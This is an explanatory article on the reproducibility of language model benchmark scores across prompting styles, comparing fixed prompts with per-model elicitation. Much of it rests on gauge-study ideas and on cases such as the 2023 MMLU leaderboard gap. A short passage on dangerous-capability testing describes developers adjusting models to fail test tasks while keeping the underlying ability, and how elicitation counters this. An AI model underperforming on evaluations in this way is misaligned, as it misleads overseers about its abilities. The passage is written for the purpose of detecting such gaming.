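# Reproducibility of language model evaluations across prompting styles

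## Prompting styles, test scores and what reproducibility means

In language model evaluation, reproducibility is how close a model's test results stay when something other than the model changes. Developers and researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks usually don't specify how to present the questions, so an evaluator has to decide whether to ask for the answer at once or for the reasoning first, and whether to show the model a few solved questions beforehand. These decisions make up the prompting style, and the same model can score very differently on the same questions under two styles that both look reasonable.

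Factories have a similar problem when two inspectors measure the same part with the same gauge and record different lengths. Engineers have standard methods for separating the variation due to the parts from the variation due to the inspectors. These methods partly apply to language models, with the prompting style in place of the inspector.

### One question in four styles

In direct answering, the evaluator asks the model for only the final answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the evaluator asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Either style can be zero-shot, with no solved examples, or few-shot, with a few solved examples before the question.

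*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates all four combinations with one arithmetic problem and the replies of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In the problem, a juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. The task is to find the number of blue golf balls. In the solved example used in the few-shot prompts, a man with 5 tennis balls buys two cans of 3 balls each.

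| Style | Before the juggler question | After the juggler question | GPT-3's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot direct | Nothing | "The answer (arabic numerals) is" | 8 (wrong) |
| Few-shot direct | The tennis problem, then "The answer is 11" | Nothing | 8 (wrong) |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Nothing | "Let's think step by step" | 4 (right) |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | The tennis problem, its working (two cans make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), then the answer | Nothing | 4 (right) |

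Eight is the total number of golf balls of any colour, so GPT-3 seems to have left out the last step when it answered directly. A current model would solve this problem easily, but evaluators still choose between the same four prompting patterns.

A template is the exact wording and layout of a prompt within a style. Replacing "Let's think step by step" with "Show your working" gives a new template in the same style. The order of the solved examples is also part of the template, and it can affect scores a great deal. In the practitioner's book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports a test of the small open model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Five orderings of the same five examples gave scores from 35.8% to 69.8%.

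### How a reply becomes a score

Evaluators usually let the model generate text and then extract its answer. Verma describes this as a chain of prompt, generated text, extractor, normalized answer and score. For example, if the model ends its working with "so 4.0 of them are blue", the extractor picks out "4.0", normalization turns that into "4", and the answer counts as right because it matches the answer key. The scoring rule is the whole procedure for judging an output right or wrong.

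A correct answer can be lost at any step. The evaluator limits how many tokens (word pieces) the model may write, and when Verma set this limit at 8, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. With a limit of 1,024, the same model scored 93.18%. No one would deliberately choose a limit of 8 for this test, but a limit that is generous for direct answers can easily cut off a chain of thought, and the evaluator would then record the unfinished response as a failure to reason.

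Extracting answers from model replies is error-prone. Verma scored the same set of GSM8K outputs with three extractors. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "final answer" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic. This kind of error should mostly affect chain-of-thought replies, since written working contains several numbers. A direct answer to a sum tends to contain only one, which almost any rule will find.

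Evaluators may also use different rules for different styles without attaching much importance to the difference. For the zero-shot styles, Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with a phrase leading into the answer (after chain-of-thought, this took a second prompt) and kept the first item in the reply that fitted the expected format. For the few-shot styles, they took the text after "The answer is", or searched from the end of the reply if that phrase was missing. They also tried two versions of the lead-in phrase. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 scored 12.7% under zero-shot direct answering with one phrase and 54.3% with the other. Its zero-shot chain-of-thought scores were 54.8% and 52.3%. The phrase only introduces the answer, yet changing it turned a 42-point gain from chain-of-thought into a 2-point loss. Guessing would score about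 50% on yes-or-no questions, so a score of 12.7% suggests that most of those replies contained no readable yes or no.

Many evaluators now use a second language model to extract answers from replies. The pipeline in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first runs each multiple-choice reply through a series of text patterns, then has a small OpenAI model identify the chosen letter, and falls back on the patterns if the model finds nothing. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a report on a training corpus, describes an extractor model instructed only to find the option the reply settles on, without solving the question. The extractor can also return "no answer" or "several answers", and the report separately gives the share of replies with one clear option. This seems a good practice because it distinguishes wrong answers from replies without one clear answer.

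There is a second route, in which the model writes nothing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question the evaluator can compute how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt and take the most probable one as the answer. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the formula. For a prompt x and an option y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ,

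log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

Every extra token adds a negative term to an option's log-probability, so long options start at a disadvantage. An option of three tokens with probability 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.125 and loses to a one-token option at 0.2. If each log-probability is divided by the option's number of tokens, the longer option wins. Some evaluators divide by length, some don't, and others subtract the log-probability the option has without the question. Papers often don't report which method was used.

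Comparing probabilities in this way is always direct answering, because the model generates no reasoning before the comparison. It is also unavailable for many commercial models because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, their interfaces often don't provide the probabilities. Where both methods are available, their scores can be close or far apart. Verma tested a model logged as Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions and got 77.2% from zero-shot generated answers, 75.2% from few-shot generated answers and 75.8% from few-shot option probabilities. A fourth set-up compared the probabilities of the answer letters after wrapping the question in the model's chat format, and gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring method relied on the letter coming first in the reply, which didn't reliably happen in that format. The same mismatch lowered a Llama model's score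 by 12.6 points and a Mistral model's by 1.6.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

NIST (1994), the US standards institute, defines repeatability as the closeness of successive results for the same quantity under the same conditions, and reproducibility as their closeness under changed conditions. It lists the observer and the method of measurement among the conditions that may change, and says that a valid statement of reproducibility must specify what changed. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, wants the unchanged conditions named too, as far as is practical. By this standard, calling a benchmark score "reproducible" doesn't mean much without naming the conditions, because the score might be similar across laboratories but differ widely across prompting styles. The changed condition of interest here is the prompting style.

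Belz (2021) notes in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* that machine-learning researchers often use "reproduction" to mean rerunning code to get the same score, which is closer to what NIST calls repeatability. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021), by Belz and three colleagues, suggests the plainer terms "reproducibility under same conditions" and "reproducibility under varied conditions". Scores are hard to reproduce even under the same conditions. Belz gathered results from several teams that had rerun one essay-grading program, and the scores ranged from 0.680 to 0.726, out of a maximum of 1, even when the teams kept conditions as similar as they could.

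Belz recommends measuring repeatability first. Without knowing how much results vary when nothing changes, an evaluator can't tell how much of the variation between styles is due to the styles. Repeated runs of a language model rarely give identical results, because the software usually picks each token with some randomness. Turning the randomness off reduces this variation, but software changes can still alter the output. Verma found that switching one low-level software component changed the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts. A repeat run should therefore use the same software as well as the same prompt.

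Neither term covers chance variation in which questions a benchmark includes. Biderman and colleagues rightly distinguish this from run-to-run variation. A model that scores 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points from the choice of questions, even if every rerun gives the same result.

The closest existing use of both terms for prompting is in Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*. To measure repeatability, they put 15 questions about bird flu to two chatbots 30 times each. To measure reproducibility, they reworded every question in five chain-of-thought framings, again with 30 runs each. Average similarity of meaning was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5, reproducibility was higher than repeatability, more likely because the two were calculated differently than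 because changing the prompt made the answers more alike. The team compared single replies for repeatability, but for reproducibility they averaged the 30 replies to each framing and compared the averages, which removes most of the run-to-run variation. The study leaves out direct answering and measures whether answers match rather than whether they are right.

### The gauge study

Manufacturers measure both quantities in one experiment, the gauge study. *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), a guide from the statistics software company JMP, describes an engineer who collects parts across the whole range of sizes, picks several operators at random and has each of them measure every part several times. Three inspectors measuring ten steel shafts twice each would produce 60 readings. Repeatability concerns the variation when one inspector measures the same shaft again, such as reading 20.01 mm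 and then 20.03 mm. If one inspector's readings average 0.05 mm above everyone else's, the difference falls under reproducibility. JMP also counts interactions between inspector and part under reproducibility, such as when an inspector reads high only on thick shafts. The analysis expresses each source of variation as a variance and compares it with the variance between the parts themselves.

The person taking the reading is usually called the appraiser or operator, but SAS's *Terminology* allows any condition that affects the measurements to fill this role, such as a set-up procedure or the temperature of the room. A prompting style therefore qualifies. The models are then the parts, the prompting styles are the appraisers, the repeated runs are the trials, and the benchmark with its scoring rule is the gauge. An evaluator with only one model can treat the individual questions as the parts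 instead.

On this mapping, the interaction between model and prompting style matters most to anyone choosing between models, because a style can change their order only if it affects their scores by different amounts. For example, a style that raises one model's score by 29 points and another's by 20 can reverse their order.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies generalizability theory, a relative of this method, to language models that grade language learners' writing. It treats prompt wording, model and number of runs as sources of variation. But in that setting, the model is one of the appraisers and the learners are the parts.

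### Where the analogy strains

Chain-of-thought prompting changes the behavior being measured, because the model writes intermediate steps and every later token depends on them. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, compares sensitivity to prompts to the test-format effect in education, where different instruments assess the same knowledge differently. That comparison fits a change of template well enough, but asking for written reasoning is more like letting the candidate use scratch paper.

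Belz uses an ancient neck ring in the British Museum to show the difference between conditions of the object and conditions of measurement. The museum has recorded seven weights for the ring, ranging from 87.2 to 92 grams. Different scales explain some of the variation, and Belz classes them as conditions of measurement. The largest drop came after conservators cleaned the ring with a scalpel and acid in 1991, which removed some of its material. Belz classes the cleaning as a condition of the object, and chain-of-thought prompting arguably belongs in the same category.

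Accuracy under direct answering and accuracy under chain-of-thought may be two different quantities. If they are, a gap between them is not a failure of reproducibility. In metrology, NIST recognizes quantities that are defined by a particular method of measurement, and requires anyone reporting one to name the method alongside the result. A model's mathematical ability could be treated as a single quantity that several methods measure imperfectly, or as a family of quantities, each defined by its method. The choice depends on what the person reading the score wants to know, and more data will not settle it.

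Prompting styles are also harder to hold fixed than inspectors. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that models often reason in writing when asked for the answer alone, so "direct" may not be the same condition for every model. A gauge study also picks its inspectors at random from the people who might do the job, whereas evaluators choose the styles they know from the handful that exist. An average over styles therefore depends on which ones they include.

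### Three models, three styles

In an invented example of this disagreement, three models take the same test under three prompting styles, one of which is zero-shot chain-of-thought. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two runs that differ by 2 points, so model A's 60 is the average of 59 and 61.

| Model | Zero-shot direct | Few-shot direct | Chain-of-thought | Mean | Best |
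| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 64 | 80 | 68 | 80 |
| B | 55 | 57 | 84 | 65.3 | 84 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

A beats B by 5 points under zero-shot direct answering and by 7 under few-shot, but loses by 4 under chain-of-thought. This is a rank flip, a reversal in the order of two models when the evaluation set-up changes. Run-to-run variation can't account for it, since A's two chain-of-thought runs scored 79 and 81 and B's scored 83 and 85. C comes last under every style. Comparing its chain-of-thought score of 60 with A's direct score of 60 would make the two models look equal, but C trails A by 14 to 20 points when both are prompted in the same style.

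Whether A or B is the better model depends on how evaluators use the rows, and they hold four views about that. Some would test every model with one fixed prompting style, in which case A wins with direct answering and B wins with chain-of-thought. Others would test each model with the style that suits it best, which puts B ahead by 84 to 80. A statistician may prefer to treat style as measurement error and report the average and spread across styles, and A has the higher average, 68 to 65.3. Someone worried about users who prompt badly would report each model's worst result across styles, which is 60 for A and 55 for B.

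## The view that every model should be tested with one fixed prompting style

The argument for a single style is that models, like exam candidates, should be tested under the same conditions. If one candidate has scratch paper and another doesn't, the examiner can't tell how much of the difference in their marks is due to the candidates. Giving every model the same prompt avoids misleading comparisons like the one between A's direct score and C's chain-of-thought score in the three-model example.

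A fixed style also limits evaluators' freedom to choose a winner, because they must name the prompt in advance. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open models on five alignment-related benchmarks and found that, on every benchmark, changing the configuration alone could reverse the order of at least one pair of models. An evaluator who chose the prompt after seeing the results could therefore pick a reasonable-looking one that gave the ranking they wanted.

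The other arguments are practical. Another laboratory can rerun a test only if it knows exactly what the model received. Fixed prompts also save work, because an evaluator who has already tested twenty models can add a twenty-first with one more run. Under a policy of finding each model's best prompt, the evaluator must decide whether to retest the first twenty every time a new prompting trick appears.

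### What has to be fixed

Naming a prompting style leaves most of the prompt unspecified. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks and collects their results, published an essay comparing how four software libraries present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The libraries are EleutherAI's evaluation harness, OpenAI's simple-evals and gpt-oss, and Groq's openbench. All four use the same questions and options.

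| Library | Request for reasoning | Requested answer format | System message | Default temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EleutherAI harness (one of several templates) | "Let's think step by step" | None | None | 0.0 |
| simple evals | "Think step by step before answering" | Last line "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss | None | A letter | None | 1.0 |
| openbench | None | Last line "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

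Temperature controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks each token, and a system message is a standing instruction that precedes the question. The gpt-oss and openbench prompts contain no instruction for or against reasoning, so a model can write pages of working before the last line that openbench requires. In the simple evals library, the system message varies by model. It is a short sentence for OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long text for two Claude models, and absent for reasoning models.

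For few-shot prompts, the specification has to include the text and order of the examples, not just their number. It also has to include the extraction code, which mattered as much as the order of the examples in Verma's tests.

Even then, two evaluators can send the same prompt and get different behavior because they run the model differently. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, and some companies that host the model allow fewer. One host never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so its low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Numerical precision is usually a smaller problem. When Li and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of their models, the median difference in score was 1.7 points, though one difference was 20.7 points.

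The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives third-party evaluators advice from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It recommends recording the model version, the host, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates, the generation settings and the scoring configuration, and keeping full logs of inputs and outputs.

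Published papers often describe their evaluations in much less detail. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluation methods. The audit was motivated by the fact that two papers can report different scores for the same model on the same test without explaining why. Four papers on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66, and eight on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, averaged 0.38. Ghaderi scored the papers alone in one pass, so another reader might give somewhat different scores.

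### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

The best-known case of this kind involved the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's model LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face's account of its investigation, compares a set of models' scores on three implementations of the test: the original code, the EleutherAI harness, which the leaderboard used, and Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). LLaMA-65B scored about 64% with the original code and with HELM, but about 49% with the harness.

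All three used the same questions and five worked examples, and none prompted the model for reasoning. Their templates differed slightly, but their methods for determining the model's answer differed considerably. The original code took the most probable of the four letters A to D. HELM took the most probable next token from the model's whole vocabulary and marked the answer right only if that token was the correct letter. The harness compared the probabilities of complete answers, each consisting of a letter and the text of its option.

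A leaderboard and a laboratory could therefore have both truthfully reported "MMLU, few-shot, direct answering" with scores 15 points apart. Supporters of standardization can fairly cite the episode as evidence, provided they accept that the standard has to cover the scoring rule as well as the prompt.

### How published standards do it

*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced a leaderboard on which every model gets the same simple prompts, with separate accuracies for all 57 subjects. The leaderboard also shows each raw prompt and prediction. This is probably its most useful feature for readers, because they can check for any formatting fault they suspect.

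The EleutherAI harness is shared code, so two evaluators who run the same version of a task send the model the same text and apply the same scoring rule. This is why Hugging Face identified the exact code version of each implementation it compared.

OLMES, a 2024 standard from the Allen Institute for AI, goes further for multiple-choice tests by fixing each test's template, five hand-picked examples, and method of adjusting option probabilities for length. It leaves the answer format open. Evaluators run each test once with lettered options and once with the model rating each answer text separately, then keep the better score. Weaker models often can't handle the lettered format, so using it alone would understate their knowledge.

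OpenAI chose a different style for its *simple evals* library, zero-shot chain-of-thought with simple instructions, because it considered this closer to how people use the models. The library's documentation describes few-shot prompts and role-playing prompts ("You are an expert software programmer...") as carryovers from testing base models, which have had no training in following instructions. OpenAI's reason for preferring one style over another is sensible, but the fairness argument doesn't provide such a reason. OLMES and *simple evals* are both careful standards, but their scores can't be compared with each other.

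### Practice in 2026

In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's design principles include comparability, which favors a common prompt, and performance optimization, which favors adjusting the prompt to improve the model's performance.

The Network, whose July guidance builds on that draft, deals with this tension by separating scoring from prompting. Evaluators should always judge outputs by the same criteria and with the same graders, but how strictly they should standardize prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. Someone looking for the upper limit of a model's capability, for example, may need to adjust the prompts and settings.

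An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its prompts and tools. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark by up to 11%. The essay from Epoch AI makes a similar division for agent tests, recommending a standardized scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial products for assessing the frontier of capability.

### When the style suits some models better

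Giving every model the same prompt can still favor one of them. When two models swap ranks between styles, as A and B do in the three-model example, the choice of style determines which one ranks higher. Choosing the style in advance is honest, but it doesn't make the comparison neutral. The Network adds that a prompt that works badly on a model "tells you little about what that model could do" with a suitable prompt.

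Supporters can reply that scores under a named prompting style are meant to measure how models compare when prompted in that style, and that they do so correctly. Tailoring prompts to each model also creates a different unfairness, because some models will get more of the evaluator's time and skill than others. Epoch AI warns that customizing the set-up for each model risks "hill-climbing on the evaluation", or repeatedly adjusting the set-up until the score rises.

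This reply works when a style is less favorable to a model, but not when the template breaks the measurement. In Verma's results, for example, Qwen3-14B scored below chance because its replies didn't begin with a letter. A fixed protocol needs a rule to catch such cases, such as a minimum share of replies with a readable answer. The two formats in OLMES and the varying system messages in simple evals suggest that people who write standards already accept a little adjustment for each model.

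### One arbitrary choice, repeated

Fixing the prompting style can improve repeatability while leaving reproducibility untested. Similarly, a factory could end disagreement between its inspectors by having one of them measure everything, but then nobody would find out if that inspector read high on thick shafts.

Princeton University researchers raised a version of this problem with NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They tested 14 models as agents in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that agents often handled real technical failures, such as timeouts, well but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. They want evaluators to vary the wording systematically. Their evidence is about rewording, not switching from direct answering to chain-of-thought, so it is more relevant to templates than to styles.

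Developers can also tune models to a well-known prompt. The Network cautions that models trained on a benchmark's format may score higher than they would on unfamiliar material. Keeping the questions private helps prevent models from memorizing answers, but it doesn't stop developers from training them on a public template.

One possible reply is that the choice of prompt no longer matters much, and the evidence is encouraging for reasoning models on simple tests. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much. Developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores also match independent results, even though the templates vary. But 198 questions are too few to rule out an effect of several points,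 and none of the four library prompts stops a model from reasoning, so the result doesn't show what happens when models must answer directly.

### The same task in three packages

The 2023 problem persists. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with three widely used packages: the EleutherAI harness, a light version of HELM, and Inspect AI from the UK AI Security Institute. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness, BBQ for social bias, and ToxiGen for recognition of implicit hate speech. The nominal settings were the same throughout: zero-shot prompts, 16-bit precision, the most probable token at every step, 300 examples and the same random seed. The model's scores still varied by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ.

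The team deliberately avoids attributing these figures to the change of software or to any other cause. The packages don't score the same thing. On TruthfulQA, the harness compares the probabilities of the answers in the benchmark's standard answer set. HELM joins the question and options into one text and ranks the results. Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A to D and uses a separate key to decide which letter is right. Several things therefore change at once between any two packages, and a comparison of final scores can't separate their effects. That would require swapping one component at a time, for instance by applying letter scoring to the harness's own prompts.

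Li and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration. It includes only one model of this size, so it can't show how large the gaps usually are, but it does show that "zero-shot TruthfulQA" doesn't fully describe a test. Supporters of a fixed style can respond by fixing the package and its version along with the prompt. The score then applies to TruthfulQA as run by, say, version 0.4.5 of the EleutherAI harness, and an evaluator who upgrades the software has to check whether older scores are still comparable.

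## The view that each model should be tested with the prompting that suits it best

A fully specified test can still measure a particular model poorly if the prompt doesn't suit that model. Supporters of tailoring the prompt to each model want a capability score to describe what the model can do. Success under any reasonable prompt is evidence of an ability, but a model that fails under one prompt might succeed under another. The highest score an evaluator finds is therefore only a lower limit on the model's capability.

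Evaluators call this search capability elicitation. It can include giving the model tools, more tokens or further training, as well as changing the prompt. The help needs some limit, because a prompt containing the answers would give almost any model a perfect score. METR (2024), an organization that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, sets this limit by how general the help is. An evaluator may add facts that would be useful on every task, such as the current date or how the tools work. If a model fails because it lacks a hint about a particular task, METR counts that as a real failure. By this rule, "Let's think step by step" is clearly acceptable, and so are solved examples if the same ones precede every question.

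### When an underestimate is the costly error

For dangerous capabilities, the highest score across prompting styles is the cautious one to use. Suppose a developer plans to release a model without extra safeguards if it scores below 60% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The model scores 45% under direct answering and 65% under chain-of-thought. Anyone trying to misuse it can ask it to reason, so the release decision should depend on the 65%. If the developer used the direct score or the 55% average, it would release the model without extra safeguards even though the model can score above the limit. An overestimate can lead to an unnecessary restriction, but the developer can lift that later.

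The UK government's AI Security Institute takes this position in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which makes avoiding underestimates of a model's abilities a key priority. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, promise to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and at least to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. Matching those people is a more definite target than finding the best possible prompt, though the AI Security Institute points out that they vary widely in skill and resources.

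A developer wants a high score on a leaderboard to advertise a model, but a low score on a danger test to argue that the model is safe to release. METR therefore treats a significant drop in score after evaluators exclude or repeat some runs as a sign of gaming. It also hopes that active elicitation will make it harder for a developer to adjust a model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability.

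### How evaluators search for the best prompt

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the test questions into three non-overlapping sets. Evaluators first try out ideas by hand on two to five questions. They then compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, and run the chosen set-up on the remaining 20–30%, which they have not yet seen. The Network calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried and why they chose the final one.

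These proportions suit large benchmarks better than small ones. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions is about 50, and a score of 75% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, twice the error on the full set. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set matters more. For a small benchmark, it seems better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for the final test.

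Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should correct spurious failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, even if they first appear in the final test. During tuning, evaluators should also try to reduce failures that reflect a real limitation, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, but they must not correct any that remain in the final test. They can stop tuning once they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure, even if new ones keep emerging. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the set-up fits the tuning tasks too closely. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and described them as reasoned guesses.

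Developers' public reporting on elicitation is uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about one model each. Anthropic reported revising prompts after studying failures in its tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind reported prompt engineering in the same area and in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported custom prompting for GPT-5 without specifying which evaluations used it. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

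A company may list its methods without showing that they are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework 50% on this point. The company named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but didn't connect them to what attackers could do.

Some of these tests also allow several attempts at each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 93% chance of at least one success in twelve. This scoring method is a sensible way to measure the threat from an attacker who can keep trying, but comparing the result with another model's single-attempt score would be misleading.

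### Optimized prompts on a fixed-prompt leaderboard

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured how much tailored prompts change results on HELM. They tested six models on seven benchmarks of general and medical knowledge and reasoning. Their baseline was HELM's zero-shot prompt without chain-of-thought. They compared it with the same instruction reformatted by DSPy (a library for building and optimizing prompts), DSPy's zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, and prompts from two automatic optimizers.

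One optimizer runs the model on training questions and keeps high-scoring outputs as candidate worked examples. It then scores 16 random sets of up to three examples on separate validation questions and returns the best set. The other optimizer also has a language model write new instructions, and searches over instructions and examples together in 13 trials. Neither optimizer has access to the test questions, and HELM scores every final output in the same way.

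The table gives each model's average accuracy across the seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | HELM baseline | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Highest of the five methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

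Using each model's best prompting method raised accuracy by about 6 points on average. The smallest gain was for o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, and the largest was for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model. Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. On a test of medical calculations, o3 Mini went from 13 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.6 points behind. That deficit is too small to rank Claude 3.7 Sonnet above o3 Mini, but the change shows that the original lead depended on the prompt. The order of the six models by overall average, however, is the same in every column.

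Giving every model the same zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt accounts for about 5.7 of the 6.1 points, so most of the benefit didn't require tailoring. The study is therefore stronger evidence against HELM's choice of direct answering than against fixed prompts in general. The team also chose the best method by its test score, which slightly favors tailoring.

Optimizing the prompt can also lower a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the optimizers had only 35 training and 35 validation questions. With the prompt that the instruction-writing optimizer chose, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the test, against 64.7% with the baseline and 68.5% with plain chain-of-thought. The small number of questions is a likely reason, but the team ran each search only once, so chance could also explain the low score.

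A set-up designed for a model may not be the one that suits it best. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two developers' own scaffolds with METR's general-purpose ones on long software tasks. When the results were repeatedly resampled, Anthropic's Claude Code beat a simple METR scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and OpenAI's Codex beat a more elaborate METR scaffold with GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with the simple METR scaffold and GPT-5 with the elaborate one. These results concern scaffolds rather than prompting styles, but they support the same advice to test what suits a model instead of guessing.

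### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 is a well-known example of comparing models that were prompted differently. Google compared Gemini Ultra's headline MMLU score of 90.0% with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score came from chain-of-thought prompting with 32 samples per question, while GPT-4's came from direct answering with five worked examples. Google's technical report, *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023), gives scores for both models under both methods.

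| Model | Five-shot | Chain-of-thought, 32 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the five-shot column, and Gemini Ultra leads by the same margin in the other. Google's ranking is defensible if each model is judged by its best score, which is 90.0 for Gemini Ultra and 87.3 for GPT-4. But the headline comparison used the best method only for Gemini Ultra, which overstated its lead by almost a point.

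The method was also more elaborate than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The model wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed, the evaluators took the majority answer, and otherwise they used the model's most probable answer without chain-of-thought. They set the required level of agreement on validation questions, which is good practice. According to the report, Gemini Ultra would have scored 85.0% if the evaluators had always taken the majority answer, so the fallback rule added 5 points. Google developed the rule while evaluating its own model, and a similar effort with GPT-4 might have found a method that suited it better.

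### Picking the best of K set-ups

The main objection to reporting the best score is that trying more set-ups raises it even when none is really better. Suppose K prompts have the same true accuracy, and their measured scores vary around it independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The highest score will exceed the true accuracy on average by

σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)],

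where the Zs are independent standard normal variables and E denotes the average. For ten prompts the second factor is about 1.54. If σ is 2 points, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will get a best score of about 73.1%. A rival of equal ability that takes the test with one prompt will appear to be 3 points worse.

| Set-ups tried | Average maximum of K standard normals | Inflation if σ is 2 points |
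| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated this advantage for a developer who tries ten variants and reports the best. The average inflation was 0.26 points with variances estimated from a task in which language models rate political ideology from 1 to 5, and 0.06 in a version based on a safety benchmark scored from 0 to 1. Averaging each ideology score over five prompts and three judge models cut the inflation by 46%, whereas eight prompts with a single judge cut it by only 12%, because most of the exploitable variation came from the choice of judge. A multiple-choice test with an answer key needs no judge, so these sizes don't apply to it, but a developer can still inflate the score by reporting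 the best of several variants.

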